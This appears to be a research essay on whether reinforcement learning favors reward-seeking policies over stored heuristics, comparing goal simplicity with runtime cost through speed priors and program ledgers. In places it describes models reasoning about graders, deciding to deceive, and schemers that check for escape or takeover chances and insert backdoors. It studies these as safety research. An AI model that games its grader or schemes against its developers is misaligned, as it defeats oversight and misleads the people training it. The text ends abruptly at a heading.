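# The runtime cost of working out what a grader rewards, weighed against the simplicity of reward as a goal

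## A short goal that takes more computation to pursue

Reinforcement learning trains a neural network by scoring its attempts at tasks. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior) to make the actions that led to a high score more likely. The score is called the reward, and the grader that computes it can be a set of automatic tests, a human rater, a reward model (a second network that predicts human ratings), or a mixture of these. An episode is one attempt at one task, with the reward given at the end. *Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 essay from Redwood Research, defines an episode more exactly as a set of actions that share a reward, so one long transcript can contain several episodes. Researchers call the trained network a policy when they are interested in the rule it uses to map inputs to actions.

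A reward-seeker is a policy that represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Whether reinforcement learning tends to produce such policies is unsettled, but *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found movement toward reward-seeking on some tasks during a training run of OpenAI's o3 model. One theoretical reason to expect reward-seekers is that "get reward" is a short goal to store. The counterargument is that this goal takes more computation to pursue, since the policy has to work out what it requires for each new task.

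### Two coding agents with the same reward

Suppose developers train a coding agent, a language model that reads and edits a software project's files, on many repositories. In each episode, the agent gets one repository and one problem to fix. When it submits its changes, hidden tests run on the code and a reward model rates it. The reward is the number of tests passed plus the reward model's score, a rule taken from *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training selects among the motives an AI might have.

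This reward differs a little from what the developers want, because some of the tests may be wrong and the reward model will have quirks. An agent that cares only about passing the correct tests therefore earns less reward than it could. High reward depends on many details that are not in the problem description.

One policy could store those particulars as task heuristics, which are rules that map features of a task directly to actions that have earned reward, with no reasoning about the grader. Examples are "handle empty input" and "keep the function signature". The policy may hold thousands of these rules. It learned them because tests and ratings favored the behavior, but the rules don't include anything about tests or ratings.

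Another policy could store a single instruction, "do what the grader rewards", and derive the rest. Given the same problem, it would reason roughly as follows: hidden tests probably call this function by name with its current arguments, so the signature must stay; tests often check edge cases, so empty input needs handling; and something may also be rating the style, so a comment is worth adding. The computation that predicts what the grader will reward on the task at hand is called grader inference.

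Both agents hand in the same code and collect the same reward, so gradient descent has no difference in score to act on. Højmark and colleagues make the similar point that a reward-seeker acts the same as an intent-follower (a policy that works out what the user or developer wants and does it) wherever the grader rewards the intended behavior. The two coding agents would write different code if their beliefs about the grader changed. If each became convinced that the hidden tests expect an error on empty input, the reward-seeker would rewrite its code, while the agent with stored heuristics would go on handling empty input as before.

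Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree, and as something that can vary with the kind of input a model receives. The same model might rely on heuristics about user satisfaction in ordinary chat and reason about graders on tasks that resemble its training environments.

### High reward without any idea of reward

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that it is not true by definition that reinforcement learning yields agents that want reward, though some writers have treated it as nearly so. In his example, a human presses a button whenever an agent puts trash in a can, and each press triggers an update. The agent's network is processing information about trash at that moment, so the update strengthens computations such as "if trash is in the center of view, grab it". It does not strengthen computations about the button, because they played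 no part in the action.

Turner considers the objection that an early agent might already think "if putting trash away leads to reward, then do it", and that training would reinforce this. He replies that if the room is blue, the agent might just as well think "if putting trash away leads to the wall being blue, then do it", since both thoughts would come before the reward equally often. He also answers the claim that selecting for high reward must select for agents that want reward. If the agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

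*Physics of RL*, an essay that models mathematically how reward-seeking might emerge, describes the limiting case of a policy that has memorized a lookup table of good actions for every training environment. For the coding agent, this would be a finished set of changes for each repository in the training set. The table earns full reward without any concept of a grader, and using it takes almost no computation because the policy only has to recognize the repository and copy out the entry. However, the table takes a lot of storage and is useless on a repository outside the training set. The reward-seeker is at the opposite extreme, since it stores only a one-line goal but needs a long derivation to work out how to act on it. Task heuristics fall somewhere between the two.

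Turner confined his essay to methods that reinforce actions directly, without a learned model of the environment. He noted that starting from a pretrained language model, as the coding agent does, changes the initial computations in a way he had not analyzed. Such a model has been trained on text about unit tests, graders and reward before its first episode, so it may well produce thoughts about the grader early on, which training can then strengthen. Turner's argument therefore shows that a policy can earn high reward without representing reward, but not that training will avoid policies that do represent it.

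### Why training might favor the short goal

The simplicity argument developed in discussions of schemers, policies that seek reward in training only as a means to some goal beyond the episode. Carlsmith (2023) examines it at length in *Scheming AIs*. In the version he takes from the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, a model consists of a world model (its stored knowledge of how things work), a procedure for choosing actions, and a goal. If two candidate models differ only in their goals, the one with the simpler goal is the simpler model overall, and training may favor it.

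Simplicity here can mean the length of the program needed to reproduce what the network does. Carlsmith often prefers a cruder measure, the number of parameters the network uses to encode the goal. On either measure, the goal doesn't have to spell out what reward is. Once the world model contains the concept of reward, the goal can just point to it ("go for that").

For the coding agents, the simplicity argument favors the reward-seeker. *The behavioral selection model* suggests that a general motive may have an advantage because it can drive well-rewarded behavior in every context and takes fewer parameters to represent than a collection of heuristics, which needs room for each rule. The essay also warns that discussions of simplicity usually measure only the goal and leave out the other weights that turn it into behavior. Carlsmith raises a related worry that schemers' additional reasoning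 may need its own parameters as well as time.

### The runtime reply

Carlsmith weighs a "speed cost" against the schemer's simpler goal. Before starting the task, a schemer has to reason from its distant goal to the conclusion that it should do well in training. A reward-seeker skips this step because it starts from reward, but it still has to reason from reward to the function signature and the empty input. The runtime reply concerns this second stretch of reasoning. The nearest thing to a published statement of this reply is a remark in *The behavioral selection model* that speed might favor collections of context-specific drives over reward-seeking.

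Spelled out, the reply has four premises.

1. The goal "do what the grader rewards" leaves the details of rewarded behavior unspecified.
2. The policy must compute those details in each episode.
3. Computation is limited, or training penalizes it.
4. The penalty exceeds what the shorter goal saves in length.

If all four hold, training should prefer the stored heuristics. Each can fail separately, and the conclusion then no longer follows.

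The one stored line that states the goal leaves the details open, but a pretrained model's world model may already specify them. For example, its general knowledge of software may include the fact that hidden tests tend to probe empty input. The network carries this world model whatever its goal is.

A reward-seeker doesn't have to repeat all its reasoning in every episode. Redwood Research notes, about a close relative of reward-seeking, that a policy can cache most of the reasoning by keeping the conclusion and dropping the derivation. But Carlsmith points out, in discussing schemers, that a cached conclusion may take up the same sort of space as a stored goal. A reward-seeker that caches "tests probe empty input" saves time but loses part of the advantage of having a short goal.

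The reply's premise that computation is limited or penalized depends on how developers set up the training. In one forward pass, a network runs through a fixed number of layers to produce the next token. A model that reasons in text before it acts can compute for much longer, unless the developers cap or penalize the text. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* guesses that speed penalties do not matter for models like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned through reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning. If that guess is correct, the reply could fail for such models even if the rest of it is right. *Physics of RL* claims that reward-seeking always does well under reinforcement learning, but it assumes a capable model and a grader the model can figure out, and it sets aside speed penalties such as a penalty on the length of reasoning.

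Even if the extra computation is penalized, the penalty might be smaller than the advantage of a shorter goal. Comparing the two requires a rate at which running time trades against length. A speed prior, which is a preference among programs that counts both, supplies that rate. Both quantities might also be too small to matter. Training has slack, so a policy can fall some way short of the best available one before training corrects it, and Carlsmith thinks that differences of this kind could easily disappear in the noise.

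Carlsmith also makes an argument about the quality of the work, which is separate from the runtime reply. He imagines two equally able people who stack bricks in the desert for a million years. One loves stacking bricks, and the other does it for a payment at the end, which he will spend on making paperclips. Carlsmith would bet on the enthusiast, who has built up tastes and heuristics about bricks for which flexible reasoning from a distant goal is a poor substitute. He calls the argument speculative and gives it little weight. The runtime reply does not depend on it, because the coding agent that reasons about its grader uses more steps than its rival even if their code is equally good.

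### What it means for training to prefer a policy

Whether those additional steps count against the reward-seeker depends on what "prefer" means. Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings. On the "contributors to reward" reading, training selects only for high reward, so a property such as speed matters only through its effect on reward. A simpler goal helps, for instance, by freeing parameters that the network can use to perform better. Additional reasoning lowers reward because an agent that uses much of its available computation to predict the tests has less left for finding the bug, and on a hard repository its code may fail.

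On the "extra criteria" reading, gradient descent favors some policies over others even when they earn equal reward. Machine-learning researchers use the term "inductive bias" for whatever inclines a learning process toward one solution for reasons other than the data. Carlsmith's possible example is a network that makes no errors on its training data but many on new data, and that can make fewer errors on new data with further training. Its training error is already zero, so something else must be moving it from one perfect fit to another. A bias toward fast computation would likewise favor other policies over the reward-seeker without reducing reward.

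If the two agents in the coding example submit the same code on every repository, they earn the same reward, and the runtime reply fails on the first reading. On that reading, it can succeed only if working out what the grader rewards lowers the agent's reward on some training tasks. On the second reading, the reply can succeed even when the rewards are equal, but it needs evidence that gradient descent disfavors slow computation, and by how much.

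In the comments under *The behavioral selection model*, one reader objected that slowness can count against a pattern of thought only by lowering reward, which would make speed an ordinary selection pressure. The respondent agreed about length penalties but gave two exceptions within the forward pass: the number of layers strictly limits the number of sequential steps, and gradient descent may also favor shorter sequences. It seems doubtful that the layer limit amounts to a preference between policies that earn equal reward. An inference that needs more steps than the network has layers cannot finish in one pass, so the slow policy either fails the task or was never available. A preference for shorter sequences would be a criterion in addition to reward, but the respondent suggested it only as a possibility.

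Hubinger has suggested to Carlsmith that the two readings are dual perspectives on the same question, provided the constants are right. Carlsmith is not convinced. He compares training to a house buyer who searches very hard for the lowest price but also has other criteria that nobody understands well. To predict which house the buyer chose, he would look at the price. By the same logic, the runtime reply is stronger when the additional reasoning lowers reward. To support the reply in the coding agent's case, one would need to find repositories where time spent predicting the tests leaves too little for the fix.

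## How program length is traded against running time

If gradient descent does favor some policies over others that earn the same reward, which of the two coding agents it favors depends on the exchange rate, meaning how much extra running time offsets a saving of one bit of description length. Computer scientists proposed exchange rates for ordinary programs long before anyone asked about reward-seeking. At those rates, saving one bit justifies a large amount of extra running time.

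### Levin's measure and the speed prior

The description length of an object is the number of bits in the shortest program that outputs it. *Kolmogorov Complexity*, an introduction by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, explains that no string needs a program much longer than itself, because a program can always contain the string and print it. A string with a pattern needs a far shorter program. For example, a short loop can print a million alternating zeros and ones. Switching programming languages changes the description length by at most a fixed number of bits.

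Description length takes no account of running time. "Try every possible change to the code until the visible tests pass" is a very short program for a coding agent, and it would run for longer than anyone could wait. Levin, in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (1984), defined a measure called Kt that counts both quantities. In bits, it is

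Kt(x) = the minimum of |p| + log₂ t(p), over all programs p that output x,

where |p| is the length of the program and t(p) is the number of steps it runs. Levin used natural logarithms for both terms, which changes the unit but not the trade between them.

The logarithm comes from the time it takes to search for a program. Suppose you can find a program that outputs x only by running candidates. You could divide your computing time among all programs so that each additional bit of length halves a program's share. A program of length |p| that needs t steps then finishes after about 2^|p| × t steps in total, and the base-2 logarithm of that total is |p| + log₂ t. Levin showed that trying candidates in order of increasing Kt solves any search problem as fast as any method can, up to a constant factor.

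*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) describes the same procedure as a series of phases. In phase i, every program of at most i bits runs for 2^(i − |p|) steps, where |p| is the program's length in bits. A 10-bit program that needs 1,024 steps finishes in phase 20, because 2^(20 − 10) is 1,024. A 15-bit program that needs 32 steps also finishes in phase 20. The two programs have the same Kt, so five extra bits of length offset a 32-fold reduction in running time.

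Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, turned the procedure into a prior, a distribution that assigns probabilities to data before any evidence comes in. Schmidhuber started from an earlier prior by Ray Solomonoff, in which each program has weight 2^(−|p|) however long it runs. In the speed prior, phase i has weight 2^(−i), and each program that finishes in that phase contributes a further factor of 2^(−|p|). Length therefore counts twice, since a longer program has a smaller weight within its phase and also finishes in a later one. Filan and colleagues proved that a program's total weight is, up to a constant factor,

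2^(−2|p|) / t(p).

Schmidhuber's reason for dividing by t(p) was partly philosophical. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, where he first set out the idea, he imagines a programmer who runs all possible universes on limited resources. Anything that takes more than about n steps to compute should then have a prior probability inversely proportional to n.

Under Schmidhuber's speed prior, saving one bit of length makes up for a fourfold slowdown. Filan and colleagues also propose a variant with weight 2^(−|p|) / t(p), which follows Levin's Kt directly, and there one bit makes up for only a twofold slowdown. Schmidhuber's prior therefore penalizes slowness less, relative to length, than Kt does. Making a program ten times slower is equivalent to adding about 1.7 bits of length under Schmidhuber's prior and log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits, under Kt.

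A choice among ten options takes 3.3 bits, and even a simple heuristic takes more. A rule that pairs a condition with an action, such as "if the function accepts a list, handle the empty list", takes about 20 bits to specify if the policy already has 1,000 concepts for conditions and 1,000 for actions. Under Kt, saving 20 bits offsets a slowdown by a factor of about a million. An agent that stores a thousand such rules uses 20,000 bits, and reasoning about hidden tests could not plausibly be 2^20,000 times slower than using the rules. If training traded length against time at Levin's rate, the runtime reply would fail, unless the reward-seeker had to store nearly as much as its rival.

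Both priors favor fast programs in the long run. Filan and colleagues prove that, as a sequence of data grows, programs whose running time grows faster than that of the best available program contribute a share of the total weight that approaches zero. The result requires the ratio of running times to grow without limit, since only then does the time term outweigh a fixed difference in length. A reward-seeker that takes twice as long on every repository is penalized by only one bit, no matter how many repositories it processes.

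### Logarithmic, linear and capped penalties

The runtime reply therefore needs a penalty steeper than Levin's. Two candidates are a linear penalty, which adds a fixed number of bits for each step, and a hard cap, which adds nothing up to a limit and rules out any program that exceeds it. The penalties below use an invented rate and limit.

| Penalty | Cost of slowing from 1,000 to 10,000 steps | Cost of slowing from 10,000 to 100,000 steps |
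|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, as in Kt | 3.3 bits | 3.3 bits |
| Linear, at 0.01 bits per step | 90 bits | 900 bits |
| Cap at 20,000 steps | nothing | excluded |

Under a logarithmic penalty, the amount added by extra computation depends on the ratio of the running times with and without it, so it shrinks as the rest of the agent's work grows. If predicting the hidden tests takes 1,000 steps, it adds one bit to the penalty for an agent that otherwise runs for 1,000 steps, but only 0.14 bits for one that otherwise runs for 10,000. A linear penalty increases by the same amount in both cases. A cap penalizes the extra steps only if they push the agent over the limit, which is most likely on the hardest repositories.

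Safety researchers have discussed how developers might build such penalties into training. *Deception I ain't got time for that*, an essay from July 2022, describes two kinds of speed prior. A max speed prior limits the computation available on any one task, while an average-case speed prior penalizes the average computation a program uses across tasks. In the essay's example of a max speed prior, a network runs a fixed number of times on each task, with its output fed back in as input, and that number is slowly raised until performance is good enough. For an average-case speed prior, training could instead penalize the average number of runs. Some developers already do something similar by penalizing the length of a model's written reasoning.

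The essay favors an average-case penalty because a program can waste computation on easy tasks without reaching a cap. It targets deceptive programs and does not count anything that contributes to good performance as misbehavior. Working out what the grader rewards does contribute to performance in training, so a reward-seeker is not wasting computation in the essay's sense. An average-case penalty would still apply to it, because the penalty covers all computation, useful or not.

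A slowly rising cap could also favor the stored heuristics. If they are enough for good performance, the heuristic agent will perform well at a lower cap than the reward-seeker, and the developers will stop raising it. However, according to the essay, the cap can only rise in jumps, because each increase adds a complete run of the network. One jump might make room for both the fix and the reasoning about the tests.

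### A ledger for three programs

One contributor to the 2022 debate about speed priors compared an honest program with two deceptive ones. All three contain the same general knowledge and the same procedure for searching for good actions given a goal. They differ in what they store and what they work out.

The fast honest program stores a routine that produces a goal suited to the current environment, and it searches for actions that achieve it. The slow deceptive program stores only the simplest possible goal, which has nothing to do with the environment. In each episode it reasons that it must get through training to pursue that goal later, works out what the environment rewards, and does that. The fast deceptive program stores both goals and a check for whether it has left training. It pursues the environment's goal until the check shows that it has left training, and then switches to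 the other goal.

In the ledger, c(·) is a component's length in bits and t(·) is its running time. The entries below give the component names in plain words.

| Program | Length | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Fast honest | c(goal routine) + c(search) + c(knowledge) | t(goal routine) + t(search) |
| Slow deceptive | c(simplest goal) + c(combining) + c(search) + c(knowledge) | t(combining) + t(finding the goal routine) + t(search) + t(planning for the outside world) |
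| Fast deceptive | c(goal routine) + c(simplest goal) + c(deployment check) + c(search) + c(knowledge) | t(deployment check) + t(goal routine) + t(search) |

"Combining" means joining the current environment and the outside world into one planning problem. The slow deceptive program has to do this because its goal lies outside training.

The fast deceptive program contains everything in the fast honest one plus a second goal and a check. It is longer and slower, if only slightly, so it loses at any exchange rate. The slow deceptive program can win, because it drops the goal routine. Search and knowledge cancel, and the bits it saves are

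c(goal routine) − c(simplest goal) − c(combining).

The extra time it takes is

t(combining) + t(finding the goal routine) + t(planning for the outside world) − t(goal routine).

The ledger's exchange rate g converts bits into the amount of time they are worth. The slow, short program wins when g(bits saved) is greater than the extra time. If the smaller terms are negligible, the condition becomes

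g(c(goal routine)) > t(finding the goal routine).

The slow program, which derives the routine again in each episode, wins only if the penalty for storing the routine is larger than the penalty for deriving it. The 2022 version of the ledger reverses the inequality sign, which contradicts its own entries. With the sign reversed, the slow program would win when the storage penalty is small and the derivation penalty is large, which is the opposite of the ledger's argument.

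The form of g depends on the penalty. With a linear penalty of λ bits per step, each bit saved offsets 1/λ extra steps, so g is multiplication by 1/λ. With a logarithmic penalty, each bit saved offsets a doubling of the faster program's running time, so the number of steps it offsets depends on that time. According to a footnote to the ledger, g(a + b) probably would not equal g(a) + g(b). With a cap on running time, the slower program is preferred if it is shorter and finishes within the limit.

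The author's intuition, which they called vague, was that at most reasonable exchange rates between program length and running time, storing a fact carries a smaller penalty than deriving it again, because a search must go through several wrong candidates before reaching the right one. Searching does take longer than looking something up, but whether the extra time outweighs the saved bits depends on the penalty. Under Kt the two can be exactly equal. Storing one fact out of 1,024 equally likely candidates takes 10 bits, and trying all 1,024 in turn multiplies a one-step program's running time by 1,024, which also adds 10 bits.

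When a program needs many facts, deriving them gives a much lower Kt than storing them. A thousand facts of this kind take 10,000 bits to store. If the program can settle each one separately, deriving them all takes about a million steps, which adds 20 bits. Storage grows with every fact, while Kt counts only the logarithm of the total search time. If each step added one bit instead, deriving the facts would add a million bits, far more than storing them.

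A reader of the ledger objected that the cancellation assumes search is a component that works with any goal, and gradient descent may never produce such a component. If the know-how for pursuing a goal is part of the search procedure, then programs with different goals have different search procedures, and c(search) no longer cancels. The author replied that such heuristics would only multiply the costs on both sides and so strengthen the argument, but that doesn't show which program the additional costs would favor.

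### The ledger for a reward-seeker

The 2022 ledger did not cover reward-seekers or stores of heuristics, so the comparison below is a new adaptation of it, not a published result. Both coding agents know the same things about software and are equally good at writing code once they know what it should do. The reward-seeker also has a pointer to the concept of reward and a routine for inferring what the grader rewards. The other agent has a store of heuristics and a way of selecting the ones that apply.

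The reward-seeker saves

c(rules) + c(rule selection) − c(pointer) − c(inference routine)

bits, and its extra running time is

t(inference) − t(rule selection).

With a linear penalty on running time, the reward-seeking agent scores better if the bits it saves exceed λ times the extra time it takes. With a logarithmic penalty, the bits saved must exceed the logarithm of the ratio between the two agents' total running times, including the time spent writing the code.

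An invented example shows how much the result depends on how running time is penalized. Suppose the heuristic agent has 1,000 rules of 20 bits each, while the reward-seeker's pointer and inference routine together take 2,000 bits. The reward-seeker is then about 18,000 bits shorter, if selecting rules adds almost no bits. Suppose also that writing the fix takes 10,000 steps and inferring the grader's demands takes another 5,000. The reward-seeker is 1.5 times slower, which adds only 0.6 bits under Kt, so it is still strongly favored. Under a linear penalty, it loses if each step adds more than 3.6 bits. A cap between 10,000 and 15,000 steps excludes it, while a higher cap allows the extra steps without penalty.

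Fewer terms count against the reward-seeker in the adapted ledger than counted against the slow deceptive program in the original. The terms for combining and for planning for the outside world disappear, because a reward-seeker starts from reward. The reward-seeker's rival also differs from the honest program in the original ledger. That program ran a routine in every environment to find the right goal and then searched for a way to achieve it, so it is more like an intent-follower than an agent with a list of rules. A result that favors the honest program is therefore weak evidence for stored heuristics.

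The 18,000-bit saving is probably an overestimate, because it should count only rules that the reward-seeker lacks, and pretraining may have given many of the rules to both agents. If 900 of the 1,000 rules are shared, the remaining 100 take 2,000 bits and the saving disappears. The reward-seeker would then lose even under Kt, though by less than a bit. The comparison therefore depends at least as much on which facts count as part of the goal as on the exchange rate.

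### Hubinger on speed priors

A penalty on running time would affect much more than reward-seeking, and one large enough to make the runtime reply work might have side effects that make it an implausible description of training. Hubinger (2022) weighed the case for and against such penalties in general in *Musings on the Speed Prior*, where he uses "speed prior" for a whole family of them. Some combine a program's length with its running time, using either the average or the maximum time over inputs. Others count the gates in a circuit or measure its depth, the longest chain of gates that must work one after another.

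The fastest algorithm can differ between these variants. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a review of the debate, gives a standard example from computer science. For one pattern-recognition problem with inputs of length N, the best program takes time proportional to N log N on a machine with one memory tape, but only to N on a machine with two. Theorists usually ignore differences of this size, but they would matter in a selection process that picks the fastest program. The size of the penalty on the reward-seeker therefore depends on what counts as a step.

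Hubinger was responding to a proposal for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. A "direct translator" would answer from the model's own knowledge. A "human imitator" would work out what a human observer would believe, and developers might not be able to tell the two apart in training. The report that posed the problem suggested penalizing computation, since looking up an answer should take less of it than simulating a person's entire reasoning. Like a reward-seeker, the human imitator predicts what an evaluator will accept.

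Hubinger argues that a speed prior may not favor the direct translator over the human imitator, because the result depends on how the prior weighs program length against running time. A penalty on time alone is useless, so the prior must also reward short programs, and the direct translator could be so much longer than the human imitator that its speed does not make up for the difference. He makes the same objection to the idea that speed priors prevent deception. Deceptive models do need additional time, but nobody knows whether the honest alternative is fast enough to make up for its additional length. Caching further weakens the argument that speed priors prevent deception.

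Hubinger's other objection concerns models that search for algorithms. The fastest such search takes whatever algorithm it can reach quickly, which is likely to be a short one and need not be the fastest. A time penalty on the outer model could therefore produce an inner algorithm selected mostly for simplicity. If a coding agent used a search like this to work out its approach to each repository, a penalty on its total running time might still leave it with a short goal such as reward. He notes that a simplicity prior may have a similar problem, since the simplest search need not use the same standard of simplicity as the prior.

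In favor of speed priors, Hubinger points to the human brain, which can draw on a large store of memory but performs serial steps slowly. The brain is a capable learner that trades program length against running time at the rate the runtime reply needs. However, this only shows that such a rate is compatible with solving hard tasks. It isn't evidence about the rate in gradient descent on artificial networks, which run on different hardware. Hubinger also considers physics, which favors a simplicity prior because the laws of quantum mechanics are short to write down but extremely slow to simulate.

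The rate at which length is traded against time is also hard to choose. Running time alone cannot define a probability distribution over programs, because infinitely many programs finish within any given number of steps. The prior must also favor short programs, and someone has to set the strength of that preference correctly. Circuit size avoids this problem, since only finitely many circuits have a given number of gates, and the number of gates is itself a kind of description length. Hubinger sees no particular reason why the balance in circuit size should or shouldn't be the right one for safety. He doubts that speed priors can solve safety problems alone, but he thinks a shift toward speed would probably make models safer, though they might perform somewhat worse.

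No training method could apply any of these priors exactly. Filan and colleagues prove that neither Schmidhuber's prior nor their own variant is computable in polynomial time. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* adds that if training could efficiently find the smallest circuit for every task, then, given an unproven conjecture, private-key cryptography would be impossible. Gradient descent can at most be biased toward fast programs, and the formal exchange rates between program length and running time are only reference points.

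### The lookup table

Hubinger argues that a strong enough penalty on running time or circuit depth leads to a pure lookup table, which is useless outside the training set. Less extreme penalties cause milder versions of the problem. In his example, a learner predicts how balls bounce in a box, and in the training data each ball collides only with its near neighbors. A simplicity prior favors one rule for collisions between any two balls. A speed prior favors checking only the neighbors, which saves time in training but fails once the balls mix.

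This matters for the runtime reply because task heuristics, like a table but to a lesser degree, add program length to save running time. The penalty on running time has to be steep enough for the heuristics to beat the reward-seeker, but not so steep that a table beats the heuristics. In the invented example, the range between those limits is wide. Storing finished changes for 10,000 training repositories at 5,000 bits each would take 50 million bits and save about 10,000 steps per repository. If the pretrained network keeps its coding skill either way, the heuristics beat the reward-seeker from 3.6 bits per step upward, and the table beats the heuristics only above roughly 5,000. The objection rules out extreme penalties, which the reply doesn't require.

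Hubinger also thinks that a diverse training set and a sensible mixture of speed and simplicity may prevent the worst failures. *Deception I ain't got time for that* suggests testing generalization during training, so that a lookup table no longer counts as good performance. For penalties as gentle as Levin's, Filan and colleagues show that a predictor based on their Kt prior makes few errors on any sequence that a program can generate in polynomial time, with the number of errors growing only with the logarithm of the sequence's length. But a penalty this gentle barely penalizes the reward-seeker for being slow, and the guarantee does not extend to a linear penalty.

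A commenter on Hubinger's essay disputed that favoring speed leads to a lookup table at all. A circuit has to find the right entry, and for an arbitrary table with n entries this takes a depth proportional to log n. With a million entries, that is about 20 levels of two-way choices. If the task is only to say whether a number is odd, a circuit can read the last digit at a small fixed depth, so computing the answer is faster than looking it up. Hubinger replied that he was assuming a task that takes more than logarithmic depth, as he expects of realistic tasks. Writing a fix for an unfamiliar repository surely does, so the correction, though right about circuits, has little bearing on coding agents.

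The commenter went further and proposed measuring speed in a physical layout, where wires take up space and signals take time to cross it. Table entries also take up space, so in three dimensions the time to reach one grows with the cube root of their number, or with the square root if heat limits how densely they can be packed. For a million entries, the cube root is 100 and the square root is 1,000. Under this measure, giant tables are slow even in the extreme case. A very large store of heuristics would also be slower, though a thousand rules would hardly be affected.

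Another commenter rejected the framework, arguing that priors over programs are almost always a poor guide to large, randomly initialized networks. On this view, the most important prior is how likely a circuit is to be present when training starts. In the theoretical limit of infinitely wide networks, gradient descent learns no new features, so a short or fast circuit that was improbable at the start has almost no influence on the output. But real networks are finite and do learn features, and the coding agent starts from a pretrained model, whose circuits are far from random. The criticism is still a reason not to calculate a number of bits from Kt and apply it to a trained network. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* also says it is unclear how directly these notions carry over to neural networks.

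### Double descent

Hubinger cites double descent, a pattern seen in actual networks, as evidence that strong selection for speed would damage performance. As developers increase a model's size, its error on new data often falls, then rises to a peak at about the size where the model first fits its training data perfectly, and then falls again. Hubinger treats size as a stand-in for slowness because larger models take more computation to run. The fastest model that fits the data would then be the smallest one that does, which sits at the peak and generalizes worst.

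One commenter replied that the experiments vary the network's width, not its depth. The units in a layer can work at the same time, so networks of equal depth run at roughly the same speed. Hubinger had already conceded part of this in his essay, writing that the argument no longer seems to hold if depth is the measure of speed, because models with very different ratios of width to depth perform about equally well. The disagreement is mostly about whether speed means the total number of operations or the number that must happen in sequence, and double descent is evidence only about the total.

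Neither reading helps much with the two coding agents. Double descent compares networks of different sizes, which developers choose before training. The reward-seeker and the agent with stored heuristics are the same size, because they are two settings of one network's parameters. A standard network performs the same number of operations in each forward pass, whichever policy it has learned. A policy can use those operations differently or write more text before it acts, but it cannot make a single pass faster by storing its conclusions.

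## The steps of inferring a grader, and which of them can be stored

Storing conclusions can still free some of a policy's operations, or some of its written reasoning, for the fix itself. How much it frees depends on how much of grader inference comes out the same from one repository to the next. Suppose the coding agent gets a repository in which a function that averages a list of response times returns wrong results. If the agent is a reward-seeker, it has to do five things:

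1. notice that something will score the work
2. identify what kind of grader it is
3. predict what that grader checks
4. derive a change to the code that satisfies the grader
5. make the change

A policy can store the result of a step in its weights (the network's parameters), where it takes up space but is available in every episode. It can also work out the result once during an episode and keep it in its context, the text it has read and written so far in that episode. If it does neither, it has to compute the result again each time it needs it.

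The five steps are a list of what a reward-seeker has to settle, and real models do not go through them in order. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, includes excerpts from the reasoning of an o3 model late in reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Metagaming is the post's term for this kind of reasoning, which is about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's own narrative. In the excerpts, the model goes back and forth between guesses and uses "evaluation" and "training" almost interchangeably.

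### What can be stored at each step

Noticing that something will score the work takes almost no time. In reinforcement learning a grader scores every episode, so a policy can store "something will score this" in its weights and never check. It needs to check only if it would behave differently without a grader, and then once per episode is enough because the answer stays in the context.

The kind of grader also stays the same throughout an episode, so the policy has to identify it only once. Often it can recognize the grader from cues in the task. If most training episodes with a repository and a bug report ended in hidden unit tests, the weights can store that association. Recognition fails when the cues are missing. In a scenario by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, a model has to log values that exceed a required limit, and the test is whether it will falsify them. In an excerpt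 on OpenAI's blog, the model speculated that another language model might score its answer for believability, that a classifier might look for signs of evasion, or that the scoring might depend on certain keywords. A policy in this position has to consider several graders, which might reward different answers.

Some predictions about what the grader checks are general, and others depend on the project. "Tests call functions by their existing names" and "tests try the empty list" hold for most repositories, so the weights can store them. But the correct result when the averaging function gets an empty list depends on the project. The tests might require zero, an empty value or an error, and the best clue is how the rest of the project treats missing data. Training on other repositories cannot store that answer for a project the policy has never seen. The agent can work it out once, write it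 in its chain of thought (the reasoning text it produces before acting) and consult it for each later edit. It would have to revise the answer if a visible test contradicted it.

Stored predictions can also be wrong. A commenter in an online discussion of the work reported that the model sometimes "remembers" being penalized for honesty on a similar task, and decides to deceive for that reason. The model may be hallucinating these memories. A model can metagame even when it is wrong about the grader. For example, it may recognize a safety test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction.

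The change depends on the code, so the policy must derive it again for every repository and often for every edit. The agent with stored heuristics has to do most of this work too, because its rule "handle empty input" doesn't specify the lines of code that would do so in a given function. The reward-seeker's extra running time therefore goes mostly to making the particular predictions and identifying graders it doesn't recognize.

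### What each policy has to work out

The table compares the reward-seeker with three other policies. All of them also have to make the change once they have chosen it.

| What the policy works out | Stored heuristics | Intent-follower | Reward-seeker | Schemer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why it should do well in training | No | No | No | Yes, from its distant goal |
| That something scores the work | No | No | Yes | Yes |
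| Whom or what to satisfy | No | Yes, the user or developer | Yes, the grader | Yes, the grader |
| What they require on this task | No, the rules cover it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which change to the code to make | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whether to act on another goal now | No | No | No | Yes |

As in the ledger, the agent with stored heuristics also has to select the rules that apply.

Schemers have the most steps to work through. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of additional reasoning that they do. They must decide to do well in training and check whether the time has come to escape or take over, and they may also undermine their developers in the meantime, for example by inserting backdoors into code. A schemer can easily store the decision to do well, but it may have to repeat the check for opportunities, since the answer can change. Carlsmith expects this check to be difficult if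 developers monitor the model closely and set traps for it. Checking too much leaves a schemer less capacity for the task and loses it reward, but waiting too long gives its developers time to improve their safeguards.

Undermining developers takes extra reasoning because the schemer needs a cover story. Carlsmith compares this to a murder investigation, in which an innocent person can recall the evening in question, while the murderer has to invent an account and keep it consistent. But a schemer can avoid this work by acting exactly like a reward-seeker until an obvious opportunity comes along. In an ordinary coding episode, its reasoning may then differ from a reward-seeker's only by a brief check for one.

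### Reward-seeking and intent-following

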